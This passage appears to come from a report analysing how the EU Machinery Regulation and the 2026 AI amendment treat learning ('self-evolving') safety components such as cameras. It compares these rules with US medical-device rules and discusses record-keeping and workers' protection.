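A cutting machine sold in Europe comes under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, which replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. The regulation uses the term "self-evolving behaviour" that uses machine learning, rather than "artificial intelligence". The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, lists six categories of product that need a compulsory third-party assessment. Two of these are safety components with such behaviour and machinery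 with such systems built in to perform safety functions. As Wolny and colleagues read the law, the camera would fall into these two categories only if it kept learning.

The European Union does not ban learning in safety functions. The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover hazards that could foreseeably arise as the machine's behaviour evolves in intended ways. The control system must prevent any change to settings or rules that could lead to a hazardous situation, including changes during a learning phase, and it must be possible to correct the machine at all times.

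What the regulation forbids depends on how "could" is read. Almost any change of weights could lead to a miss in some picture, so a literal reading would forbid all learning in the camera's network. A more workable reading forbids only changes that might take the risk beyond the level the manufacturer has justified. Under that reading, the camera with the adjustable threshold would be allowed, because the assessment covers its worst setting. Both readings forbid unrestricted learning. On the more workable reading, the regulation comes close to distinguishing bounded from unbounded adaptation, whereas ISO/IEC's table excludes both from the safety function.

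| | US medical devices | EU machinery |
|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Law since December 2022; guidance reissued in August 2025 | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
| Who examines future changes in advance | FDA | The manufacturer, and a third party if the safety function is self-evolving |
| Learning in use | Possible if the plan specifies the changes | Possible if the changes could not lead to a hazardous situation |
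| Unplanned change that affects safety | Generally needs a new authorisation | May be a "substantial modification" |

The last entry is narrower than it sounds. A substantial modification is one that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan and that creates a hazard or increases a risk. It must also make further protection necessary, such as a new guard that requires changes to the safety control system. Suppose a factory retrains the camera on pictures from its own site, and the camera begins to miss people. If reloading the old weights solves the problem, no new guard is necessary, and the retraining may not count as a substantial modification, although it would clearly be a modification under IEC 61508.

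The rules on records are stricter for learning systems. Any machine must log each version of safety software uploaded to it and keep that record for five years after the upload. A self-evolving machine must also record data on its safety-related decisions and keep the data for a year. The regulation allows both records to be used only to prove conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request.

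*Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) describes a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague who steps out from behind some boxes. The driver and the safety representative have no record that would show whether the sensors or the training data were to blame. If the system's weights were frozen, the duty to record decisions would probably not apply to it. If it was still learning, the record would exist, but the regulation gives the driver no right to see it.

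### The amendment of July 2026

The European Union changed the rules again with the Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026. Until then, AI safety components in machinery were due to come under both the Machinery Regulation and the technical requirements of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. Under the amendment, only the Machinery Regulation sets their technical requirements. The European Commission must adopt delegated acts adding health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to that regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

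Ståhl and Romani call the interval a limbo for workers' protection, but EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, points out in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the existing health and safety requirements still apply in full. The same amendment also postponed the AI Act's requirements for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028, so they would not have applied to machinery any sooner if it had stayed under that Act. Still, for about 18 months after January 2027, manufacturers will have only general requirements to apply to AI. In the meantime they may rely on harmonised standards written for the AI Act, once those exist. Ståhl and Romani object that a standard cannot create a protection that the law does not guarantee.

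The present rules on self-evolving behaviour cover only machines that change themselves, so a change in workers' winter jackets would not trigger them. For a fixed camera in a changing factory, the most useful addition may come from Article 72 of the AI Act, which requires providers to monitor their systems after sale. The delegated acts have to reflect that article.
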